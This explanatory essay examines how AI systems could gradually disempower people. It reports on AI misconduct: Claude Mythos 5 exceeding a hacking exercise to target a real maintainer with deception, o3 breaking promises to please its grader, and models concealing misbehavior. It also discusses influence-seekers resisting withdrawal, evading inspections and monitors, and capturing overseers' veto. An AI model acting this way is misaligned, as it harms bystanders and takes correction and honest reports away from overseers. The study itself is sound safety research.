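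Davidson asked Kulveit why officials wouldn't foresee the problem and change the AI's goals. David Duvenaud, another author of the paper, takes this possibility seriously. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in August 2025 and published in January 2026, he called good advice from aligned AI the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that governments would let everyone have it. An AI that fully served its user could help organize a protest or a coup, so citizens might get "hobbled civilian versions" instead. One of the authors also asked Davidson why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today. Davidson replied that AI advisers would probably warn of mass death, but might not warn strongly enough about a future that was merely much worse than it could have been.

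These replies make it plausible that leaders could keep their titles while losing control, but they don't explain what would stop a leader who noticed the loss in time from reversing it.

### When everyone sees the problem

Duvenaud also replies that seeing a disaster coming is often not enough to prevent it. People can see a world war approaching and make it more likely by trying to avoid it. On a smaller scale, everyone in a growing company can see it becoming more bureaucratic and still fail to stop it.

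Another of the paper's authors suggested in the comments why AI leaders might fail to make a deal. Cooperation would produce gains, but there is no obviously correct way to divide them, so the parties could argue until it was too late. Some leaders might also accept a future in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. Each leader who accepts this puts pressure on the others, since even someone who cares about the distant future needs to keep enough power in the meantime. And if the safest AI is slower or more expensive, competition could prevent people from using a solution they already have.

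Davidson also tries to make the opposing case, starting from similar pressures. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, spread over several rival blocs, and hundreds of firms that adapt their models. The AI doesn't seek power, but it puts part of what it produces toward things that no person values. Owners who use it anyway get ahead of those who hold back. They come to believe whatever justifies their choice, for example that AI deserves a share of the economy, or that what happens in twenty years doesn't matter. By the end of the scenario, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that give their owners a tiny benefit and put more than 99% of what they produce toward things that no person values.

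This could happen while everybody gets richer. In an invented example, careful and hasty owners each start with 50 units of wealth. The careful owners' wealth grows by 5% a year. The hasty owners' AI produces growth of 10% a year, but the owners receive only 7%. The other 3% goes to projects that no person values, which also grow by 10% a year.

| | Start | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
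| Careful owners' wealth | 50 | 169 | 573 |
| Hasty owners' wealth | 50 | 271 | 1,473 |
| Projects no person values | 0 | 270 | 4,397 |
| Share serving people | 100% | 62% | 32% |

After fifty years, people as a whole are about twenty times richer, but two thirds of the economy does nothing for them. Davidson expected people to copy those who were flourishing. In this example that would make things worse, because the hasty owners are the ones flourishing. Copying successful people corrects a harmful practice only when it leaves those who adopt it poorer than their neighbors, and haste makes owners richer than their neighbors at everyone's expense.

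Nothing in the table prevents the owners from changing course in year 50. Davidson admits he is confused about why people could never regain control if the AI systems weren't seeking power. His scenario suggests some reasons. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree, and since none of them expects to die, their selfish reasons for acting are weaker. Countries might also be unable to trust each other's AI. A country would want its own AI to inspect a rival's code and training data to verify that the rival's system would keep an agreement, but the rival won't give access to an AI that it hasn't verified itself. These are serious obstacles, but better inspection methods might remove the last one, and countries have reached difficult agreements before.

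The changed beliefs are a different kind of obstacle, because if people came to think that AI should inherit the economy, no one would ask for a correction even if it were easy. Davidson found this version of the argument more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such a large cultural shift unlikely. He argued that cultures often change because older people die, and he expects people in this future to live much longer. One of the paper's authors answered that old people usually lose influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch, and that the paper predicts almost everyone will lose influence in the same way.

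A change of mind isn't always a loss of control, because people might hand over decisions for good reasons. Davidson thinks failing to hand them over to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. The worry is that a belief could spread because it is profitable to hold, whether or not the arguments for it are good. The resulting loss of control could last without anyone resisting correction, but Davidson's scenario shows only that this is conceivable.

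### How a check can select for what it misses

To correct a fault, people have to detect it and then check whether the correction worked. Both steps usually rely on a proxy for the fault. If the café company adds a test for flattery, engineers will keep changing the chatbot until it passes, but it may still flatter customers in ways the test doesn't detect.

Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way. A drug kills the susceptible bacteria, while a few that happen to carry a protective mutation survive and multiply. The next infection is harder to treat, although no bacterium knew about the drug or tried to evade it.

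Suppose a regulator inspects 10,000 chatbots every month and withdraws those it catches flattering users. At first, 1,000 of them flatter openly and 100 do so subtly, say by leaving out bad news. The inspection catches 90% of the open flatterers but only 5% of the subtle ones.

| Inspection | Open flatterers before | Subtle flatterers before | Share of all flatterers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 100 | 82% |
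| Second | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| Third | 10 | 90 | 13% |

The inspections remove more than 90% of the flatterers in three months. But each inspection catches a smaller share of the remaining flatterers than the last, even though neither the test nor any chatbot has changed. The regulator sees only the number of withdrawals, which falls from 905 to about 14 and looks like success.

If subtle flattery also attracts users, it can spread despite the inspections. With the 8% monthly advantage that gushing had over plain in the earlier example, the ratio of subtle flatterers to honest chatbots would be multiplied by 1.08 × 0.95, or about 1.026, each month. After five years, the ratio would be almost five times as high. To keep it from rising, the regulator would have to catch at least 7.4% of the subtle flatterers each month.

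Experiments suggest that real training can work like this. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, the filter stopped one kind of lie, and training then favored manipulation that it was worse at detecting. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalizing models for visible misbehavior could teach them to conceal it. Both results can occur without a model setting out to hide anything, although a model that hid its behavior on purpose would be harder to catch.

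Davidson's case depends on truthful AI advisers, and he considers how the same pressure could affect them. Even if companies knew how to build them, customers might prefer AI that flattered them and their political side. A company that sold such AI might also deceive itself about it, leaving its own staff without an honest adviser. Davidson thinks this could happen but doesn't consider it a large danger. Employees would have strong reasons to want the truth, and AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, so its truthfulness might carry over to questions they can't check. The inspection example gives some reason to doubt this, because selection for honesty on checkable questions doesn't distinguish an AI that is honest everywhere from one that is honest only on those questions.

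Antibiotic resistance also shows why concealment need not be permanent. Doctors learn that a drug has failed because the patient stays ill, and they can switch to another drug or combine several. The café company could similently stop relying on transcripts and check how many of its users' cafés were still open a year later. A chatbot that had passed the transcript check because of its phrasing would gain nothing from that phrasing in the new check. So selection for concealment makes faults harder to find and can mislead people about how well they are doing, but they can still check in a different way. The danger is greater when a harm has no sign as visible as a patient who stays ill.

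### Fading skills and the price of stopping

Studying slow risks takes people who know how. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments could lose these people through the way they respond to crises. Each visible emergency takes money and experts away from preventive work, and analysts who want to study slow risks get tired of the interruptions and leave. As human judgment weakens, handing more decisions to AI looks more sensible, and doing so weakens human judgment further. Sahoo argues that recovery is no longer feasible once skill falls below some threshold.

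In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach this threshold in 15 to 20 years. With safeguards such as formal ways to contest AI decisions, they still reach it, but in 25 to 35 years. These figures come from a model, not from any real institution. The claim that recovery is infeasible also rests on an assumption about incentives. Sahoo grants that an institution could in theory rebuild its expertise, but expects that no rational institution would pay for it while competing with AI and dealing with crises.

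A simple example suggests how correction might get harder over time. Suppose a government has 100 people who can audit the AI in its tax system, and it stops training new ones. If a tenth of them leave each year, about 35 remain after ten years, 12 after twenty and 4 after thirty. Suppose the government then resumes training, and each auditor can train one newcomer every two years. Getting back to 100 takes about 4 years from 35, 7 years from 12, and 11 years from 4. Delay slows the recovery, but the government can still rebuild the team while any auditors remain. Once they have all gone, AI could teach new ones, but they would be learning from the kind of system they were supposed to check.

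Evidence that AI weakens people's skills is still limited. Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list* cites a survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025), in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. This is a correlation between self-reported measures, so it can't show whether AI weakened anyone's skills or whether they could regain them.

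Dependence is a problem even where the skills survive. Duvenaud expects that putting a human surgeon in charge will one day seem as irresponsible as letting a child operate. If AI surgeons are much better by then, switching them off would immediately cause more deaths, while the benefit of keeping human surgeons in practice would be distant and hard to prove. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, argues that people could permanently lose power even if they were able to shut their AI systems down. That is plausible if shutting them down would itself cause a disaster. But people can still stop gradually, with less harm, if they start early enough. A hospital, for example, can train human surgeons for several years before it reduces its use of AI.

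Sahoo's remedies depend on starting early. They include constitutionally protected budgets for preventive work and a rule that people must deliberate on certain important decisions themselves, partly to stay in practice. Both would be inefficient in the short run, so a government that adopted them would have to accept falling somewhat behind its rivals.

### Resistance and its limits

Most of these arguments treat the public as rather passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes this his main criticism of gradual scenarios. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that feedback in both only makes things worse, and that neither properly allows for people who understand what is happening, organize and fight back.

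Jedlička proposes adding the mechanisms through which societies have changed the course of earlier technologies. People react to their beliefs about a technology as well as to its effects, just as a rumor of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. Warnings about AI could therefore help prevent the predicted outcomes. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people expect a technological breakthrough strongly enough to redirect AI development, perhaps before the breakthrough happens. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may also be skilled professionals who are good at organizing, and he mentions the American screenwriters who went on strike and demanded protection from AI.

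He also expects regions to take different paths. The European Union has strong traditions of labor protection and social security, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict how companies use AI. If one region lost control, others might be able to learn from it. This is a fair criticism of any scenario that treats the whole world as one society, although regions that limited their use of AI could still lose out to those that didn't.

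Jedlička's historical examples give mixed support to his position. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, but he acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting effect. In his example of lock-in, the United States once had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges. Most of the country eventually changed to one standard, so even an expensive arrangement was reversible, but he attributes the change largely to the Civil War and the Union's victory. He also accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people could still lose control permanently.

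So he shows that a smooth decline is unlikely, but not that people would win. Whether they could win depends partly on force. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-equipped security services could hold off a revolution, though Jedlička complains that they say little about how the conflict would go. Duvenaud, who gives more detail, says that if robots replaced the soldiers who can now refuse orders, whoever could command the robots would have control, and unarmed people could do little about it.

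This is the strongest reason to think that a loss of control could become irreversible even without AI that plans to prevent correction. The robots would only need to follow an order, perhaps one a government gave years earlier to protect data centers from sabotage. Someone would have planned that defense, but the wider loss of control it later protected could have happened without anyone planning it. The argument holds only if states automate their forces almost completely and leave no dependable way to countermand the order. The leaders in Davidson's scenario would have strong reason to keep such a way for themselves, but much less reason to share it.

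Duvenaud thinks the outcome depends on whether people get better at coordinating before they lose too much influence. People still have a great deal of influence but are bad at coordinating. He expects AI to make coordination easier, possibly through systems that all sides can inspect and trust to enforce an agreement. But he also expects human influence to shrink in the meantime, and he doesn't claim to know whether enough will be left by then.

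## What changes when the AI system itself plans

Robots that protect a bad arrangement by force still need someone's order, but an AI system that plans could protect one without being told to. It could predict that people were about to change something and act before they did. Davidson couldn't see why people would never regain control from AI that wasn't seeking power, but a permanent loss of control is easier to explain if the AI plans.

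### Two chatbots that give the same answer

Suppose the café company has two chatbots. Ratings and product tests have made one of them flatter people out of habit. The other aims to keep its users and chooses each reply by predicting what will make them stay. Both tell the café owner that her plan is exciting, so that conversation can't reveal which is which, but they behave differently when circumstances change.

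If an owner writes that her café has burned down, and nothing like this came up in training, a system that flatters out of habit may praise her energy, while one that plans can predict that praise would drive her away. Selection can correct the habit by keeping versions that handle such messages better, but only after the messages start to arrive. Language models carry habits over to new situations quite well, so the difference is often smaller than in this example.

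A planner that forecasts correctly can also accept a loss now for a later gain without needing a trial first. Selection can favor the same behavior, but only after a trial long enough to include the gain, as with the adviser that cultivated reliance.

Selection can also produce systems that behave differently when watched, if some cue shows when someone is watching. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to tell vulnerable users from the rest in much the same way. But this can take a long time. Suppose one version in a thousand flatters only when no reviewer is reading, and this gives it the same 8% monthly advantage that the gushing version had over the plain one. It would need about 90 months to become as common as all the other versions together. Gradient descent could get there much sooner, since one training run has many steps. But it would still need plenty of examples with and without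 a reviewer, whereas a planner only has to find out once that reviewers exist.

Selection has a harder time imitating a planner's timing. It can produce plants that flower as the days lengthen because spring comes every year, but it can't directly favor a move that makes sense only once, such as waiting until the last engineer who knows how to retrain the chatbot has left. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this limit with a simple learning program. As the Price equation predicts, a trait that accompanied well-rewarded actions spread even though it didn't affect the reward. A trait that none of the actions displayed could neither spread nor decline. A general habit of seizing opportunities could still spread through small occasions and then matter on a big one.

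A planner can also adapt to a correction before it arrives. If the company announces in March that it will test for flattery in June, a planner could become candid in May or spend the spring persuading staff that the test is a bad idea. The announcement would have no effect on a fixed habit. Selection adapts after a correction has removed some variants, as with bacteria and antibiotics, and it can appear to anticipate only corrections that recur in the same form.

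### How selection can produce a planner

The two explanations aren't rivals, because selection can produce systems that plan, as evolution did with animals. Varied tasks may lead training to do the same. A habit that works for one kind of task gets practice only on that kind. A general method, such as working out what the grader wants and then doing it, gets practice on all of them. (A grader is whatever scores the system's outputs, usually another program.)

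In an invented example, a training run has 1,000 tasks, and each task makes every strategy that works on it 1% stronger. A habit works on only one kind of task, while a general method works on all of them but starts out a thousand times weaker than any habit. If all the tasks are of one kind, the method and the habit gain equally, so the method stays a thousand times weaker. If the tasks are split evenly into ten kinds, each habit gains from only 100 tasks, while the general method gains from all 1,000 and ends up almost eight times as strong as any habit. This assumes that practice on one kind of task carries over to the others, which may not hold in a real model.

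*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a mathematical toy model of reinforcement learning. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to become dominant, but with enough variety it can still do so. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) describes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers verified the framework on several kinds of training, which supports its account of how traits spread more directly than its prediction about future models.

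The prediction poses a problem for developers, because varied training is also a standard way to make a model more useful and to keep it from learning habits that work in only one setting.

### Reward-seekers and influence-seekers

A system that has learned to pursue a good score may have no other aims. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, distinguishes several aims that would all do well in training. It uses "fitness-seeker" for a system that aims to be selected, or to achieve something that leads almost directly to selection.

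A reward-seeker aims for a high score on its current episode, meaning the set of actions that share one reward. An influence-seeker aims to be the pattern of reasoning that guides the AI once people are using it, even if it gets less reward now. This meaning of influence-seeking is narrower than the earlier one, which doesn't require such an aim.

In the café company, a reward-seeking chatbot would praise the owner as long as praise earned ratings, regardless of whether the company would replace it tomorrow. An influence-seeking chatbot would accept somewhat lower ratings if candor made the company more likely to keep it. The two might never behave differently in ordinary conversations.

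Redwood Research also discusses schemers, which seek to be selected only as a means to another goal, such as a particular future for the world. A schemer has to keep working out that doing well in training serves its distant goal. If that extra reasoning never changes what it does in training, the reasoning may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker, a system that pursues fitness for its own sake. Redwood treats this as a reason to take fitness-seekers seriously and doesn't claim that training must produce them. Systems might instead end up with a mix of habits that together score just as well.

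Developers can try to detect a reward-seeker with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated environment. A reward-seeker that believed them would set its reward to the maximum, even though this would reveal its reward-seeking. An influence-seeker would hold back, because it could lose its influence by misbehaving. The test depends on the model trusting the developers, but the model might suspect that they will interrupt it and train against whatever it does.

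Training against the reward-seekers that such tests reveal could leave influence-seekers, schemers, or reward-seekers that have learned not to believe the test. The regulator's inspections of flattering chatbots had a similar effect, but the surviving chatbots could only go on as before. A surviving influence-seeker could work out what the next inspection would look for, which is one way Christiano's "bang" could happen.

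Redwood describes these types as idealized and expects real systems to be mixtures. A second essay, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, explains why it considers fitness-seekers safer than schemers. It is often cheap to give them what they want, they may care only about their own task, and people will probably notice their misbehavior at first. Still, it describes four routes to human disempowerment:

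- Systems do well only on what people can check, so research on AI safety looks better than it is.
- One copy adopts a more ambitious aim and passes it on to others, for example through shared memory.
- Hostile people or other AI systems offer a fitness-seeker the reward it wants in return for help.
- A very capable system takes control because that is the most reliable way to secure its reward.

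The first route needs very little foresight and closely resembles Christiano's whimper. The last needs a planner, but not one that is hostile to people or has ambitious goals. Redwood acknowledges that all four routes are speculative, but points to current models that hardcode the answers to tests and play down problems in their work.

### Testing for an aim behind the behavior

A program's habit can look like an aim. The designers of one well-known game-playing program rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Moving the coin was the only way to show that the program wasn't pursuing it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this sort of problem on a large scale. Researchers lacked a principled way to predict what such agents would do in unfamiliar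 environments, so the study evaluated agents from more than 100 training sequences in more than 250 of these environments.

A language model that seeks its grader's approval and one that aims to help its users will behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what a model believes about its grader.

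Telling the model in a prompt what the grader and users prefer doesn't work well, because it may treat the statement as a test. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader preferred one way of writing a piece of code and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never described an AI system acting on these preferences, so the model had no example to imitate. The researchers measured reward-seeking as the difference between the two copies in how often they produced a given style.

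A fixed habit would produce no gap, because neither style is better and both copies started with the same habits. The opposing party also matters, because when the researchers changed beliefs about only one party, models drew conclusions about the others. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style, and reasoned that the leadership must want to follow the law.

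The main model tested was OpenAI's o3, in versions saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In the longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow over the run across 14 coding evaluations, though more strongly in some than in others. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more deferential to everyone.

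Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

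The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on its prediction of what its grader would reward. In a simpler case, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. They also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, and its average gap rose from 33 to 86 points. The average gap changed much less for a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

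This is good evidence that some trained models represent their grader and act on what they believe about it. It is weaker evidence of planning, because a model can do whatever it thinks will score well on the current task without planning beyond it. The measure also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another aim. The results come from unfinished versions of o3, mostly on coding tasks, not from the released product.

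In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project from December, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3 but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Differences in the amount or variety of training could explain the result, but so could something peculiar to OpenAI's run.

### The Claude Mythos 5 incident

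The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in July 2026. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

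In the most serious run, the AI system tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model's conduct looks planned, since many of its steps made sense only as ways to get the data. But it had also described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If it believed this and would have stopped had it thought they were real, the incident reflects a misunderstanding more than a willingness to harm people.

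Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation with replays without an internet connection. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm anyone and whether the exercise allowed it.

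After about four additions, the model said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. After sixteen, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

As in the test for reward-seeking, the researchers changed what the model had reason to believe and watched whether its behavior changed. The evidence about the maintainer changed the model's answers but not its behavior, so the belief that he was simulated probably wasn't why it was willing to attack. A direct prohibition usually did change its behavior, but it failed three times out of 25, which is a lot for such a clear instruction.

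The model also sometimes inferred that the maintainer was an AI because his project contained instructions for an AI assistant, which a human programmer might well include. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the model made, all of them supporting the conclusion that it was in a simulation. They call this "motivated reasoning", and it can also mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning would have justified its actions.

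The model's intent is only partly clear. It was trying to get the data, and nothing in the replays suggests that it wanted to hurt the maintainer for its own sake. It is harder to tell whether it foresaw the harm or failed to consider it. Across the models tested, written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack. The rest look more like neglect, although a model can take something into account without writing it down. AISI suggests that training for good behavior may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but testing this would require details of how Anthropic trained the model.

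Another limitation of the replays is that the maintainer was simulated, so a model that suspected this was right, even if its arguments were poor. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because the model suspected a simulation too often for its results to be reliable. The replays also began with the attack already prepared and didn't test whether the model would resist retraining or seek power beyond the task.

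Mythos 5 was one of six models, out of the seven compared, that often attacked even though they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, may have done better partly because it more often recognized that the replay might be a test of its behavior, which generally led models not to attack. This is a real example of a model's conduct depending on whether it thinks someone is watching, and it makes Opus 5.5's better result hard to interpret.

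Nobody has shown which training pressures produced Mythos 5's conduct. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, along with security failures. It looked for the source of the motivated reasoning in its own incident with the model and found no single cause, though such reasoning has become less common across its released models. Selection for finishing hard tasks is a natural explanation, but it is still only a guess.

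### A planner that wants people to do well

Mythos 5 had a narrow task and gave too little weight to people outside that task. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a system that did value everyone's welfare couldn't be trusted with control either, even if it were the only such system and had no competitors.

Suppose a single AI system runs a country's hospitals and aims to promote the welfare of the whole population. A board of officials can override it, but the system expects every override to carry some chance of making people worse off. Killing or injuring people would defeat its aim, but it can make overrides less likely in other ways, perhaps by choosing reassuring facts for its reports or by making itself too useful to switch off. The board then keeps its legal power but never uses it.

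Clark calls the power to override a veto, and asks whether a welfare goal would make it too costly for the system to capture the people who hold it. The difficulty is that they are few. On Clark's assumptions, the goal deters capture only if:

share of the population who hold the veto ≥ share of the goal that capture would recover

In a hypothetical case, 800 of 8 billion people hold the veto, or one in ten million. Even if capture destroyed everything good in those people's lives, total welfare would fall by a ten-millionth. If capture secured an extra thousandth of the achievable total, the gain would be 10,000 times the loss. The loss would equal the gain if 8 million people held the veto.

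The calculation adds up individuals' welfare and counts a loss only for the captured officials. Someone who thinks self-government is a large part of everyone's welfare would reject both assumptions, because on that view capturing the board would harm the whole population. The formula also sets the achievable total equal to present welfare, which Clark assumes without evidence.

The most important condition is that the system regards its goal as settled, meaning it sees no chance that an override would correct a mistake in the goal or in its own work. A system that thought it might be wrong would have a reason to keep the board independent, since the board might notice the mistake. Clark accepts that the argument can reverse for systems that think they might be wrong, and that nobody knows how common it will be for systems to regard their goals as settled. He also describes the result as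 an incentive rather than a prediction, because the drawbacks of trying to capture the board may outweigh the gains.

The argument shows that a good aim is not enough to prevent gradual loss of control, which can happen without competition or a hostile machine, though it doesn't show that a benevolent AI system would take control. Selection might produce a similar result even if the systems didn't plan ahead. If governments kept the systems that officials seldom overrode, they could end up with systems that were good at avoiding overrides, whether or not those systems ran hospitals well.

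### How the remedies differ

If the café company's problem is a selected habit, the remedy is to change what the company selects for. It could score chatbots by whether users' cafés are still open after a year, or give models no credit for slow effects on users. A system that plans can respond to such a change in ways that a system with only a selected habit can't. The table shows what one would expect from Redwood's account.

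| What the company does | Selected habit | Reward-seeker | Influence-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores chatbots on surviving cafés | Flatters until retraining weakens the habit | Switches when it learns of the new score, and looks for cheap ways to raise it | Does what keeps it in service, and may try to affect the choice of score |
| Rewards only immediate results | Loses the support that slow effects gave it | Has little reason to look past the current task | May still act for later influence |
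| Checks without warning | Behaves as usual | Behaves as usual if it can't tell | May behave well all the time until the stakes are high enough |
| Plans to withdraw the model | Does nothing | Has little reason to object unless its current reward is at stake | Has a reason to prevent it |

A reward-seeker can be easier to redirect than a system that acts from habit. Redwood Research expects that a little training on a better measure, or perhaps only a truthful description of it, would change a reward-seeker's behavior. Developers would therefore have reason to be honest about rewards, because a system that caught them lying would stop believing them. They might also be able to satisfy a reward-seeker with few resources, by giving it the reward it wants as long as it appears to cooperate, whereas they can't make such a deal with a market or a training process.

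Redwood also suggests using reward-seekers to monitor one another, because a system that cares only about its own reward gains nothing by hiding a copy's misbehavior. This becomes less reliable as systems become capable of deceiving or persuading their monitors. An influence-seeking monitor might stay silent from the start, because reporting a copy could lead people to withdraw them both.

Preventing fitness-seeking would be better. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it no longer means going against their wishes. Redwood expects this to make fitness-seeking less likely. MONA's short horizons might produce a system that cares only about the reward for each single action, and taking over anything in one action is very hard. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for reward-seeking in the middle of training, since a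 finished model may already have learned to look well behaved.

Other measures work without a diagnosis. After the incident, AISI began strengthening the barriers around its tests and monitoring the tests more closely, so that a model can't reach real people whatever it is trying to do. Its researchers also recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says it knows it is in a simulation. Clark wants a veto that imposes little burden on an AI system but is hard to evade. By his formula, giving the veto to more people would help, though a system overseen by millions might be slow to correct.

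All of this depends on developers keeping some checks that they never train against. Redwood thinks this wouldn't be exceptionally hard if developers weren't in a race. But if training keeps producing systems that fail those checks, a developer must release a model it knows to be flawed, train against the warning signs until they disappear, or fall behind its competitors.
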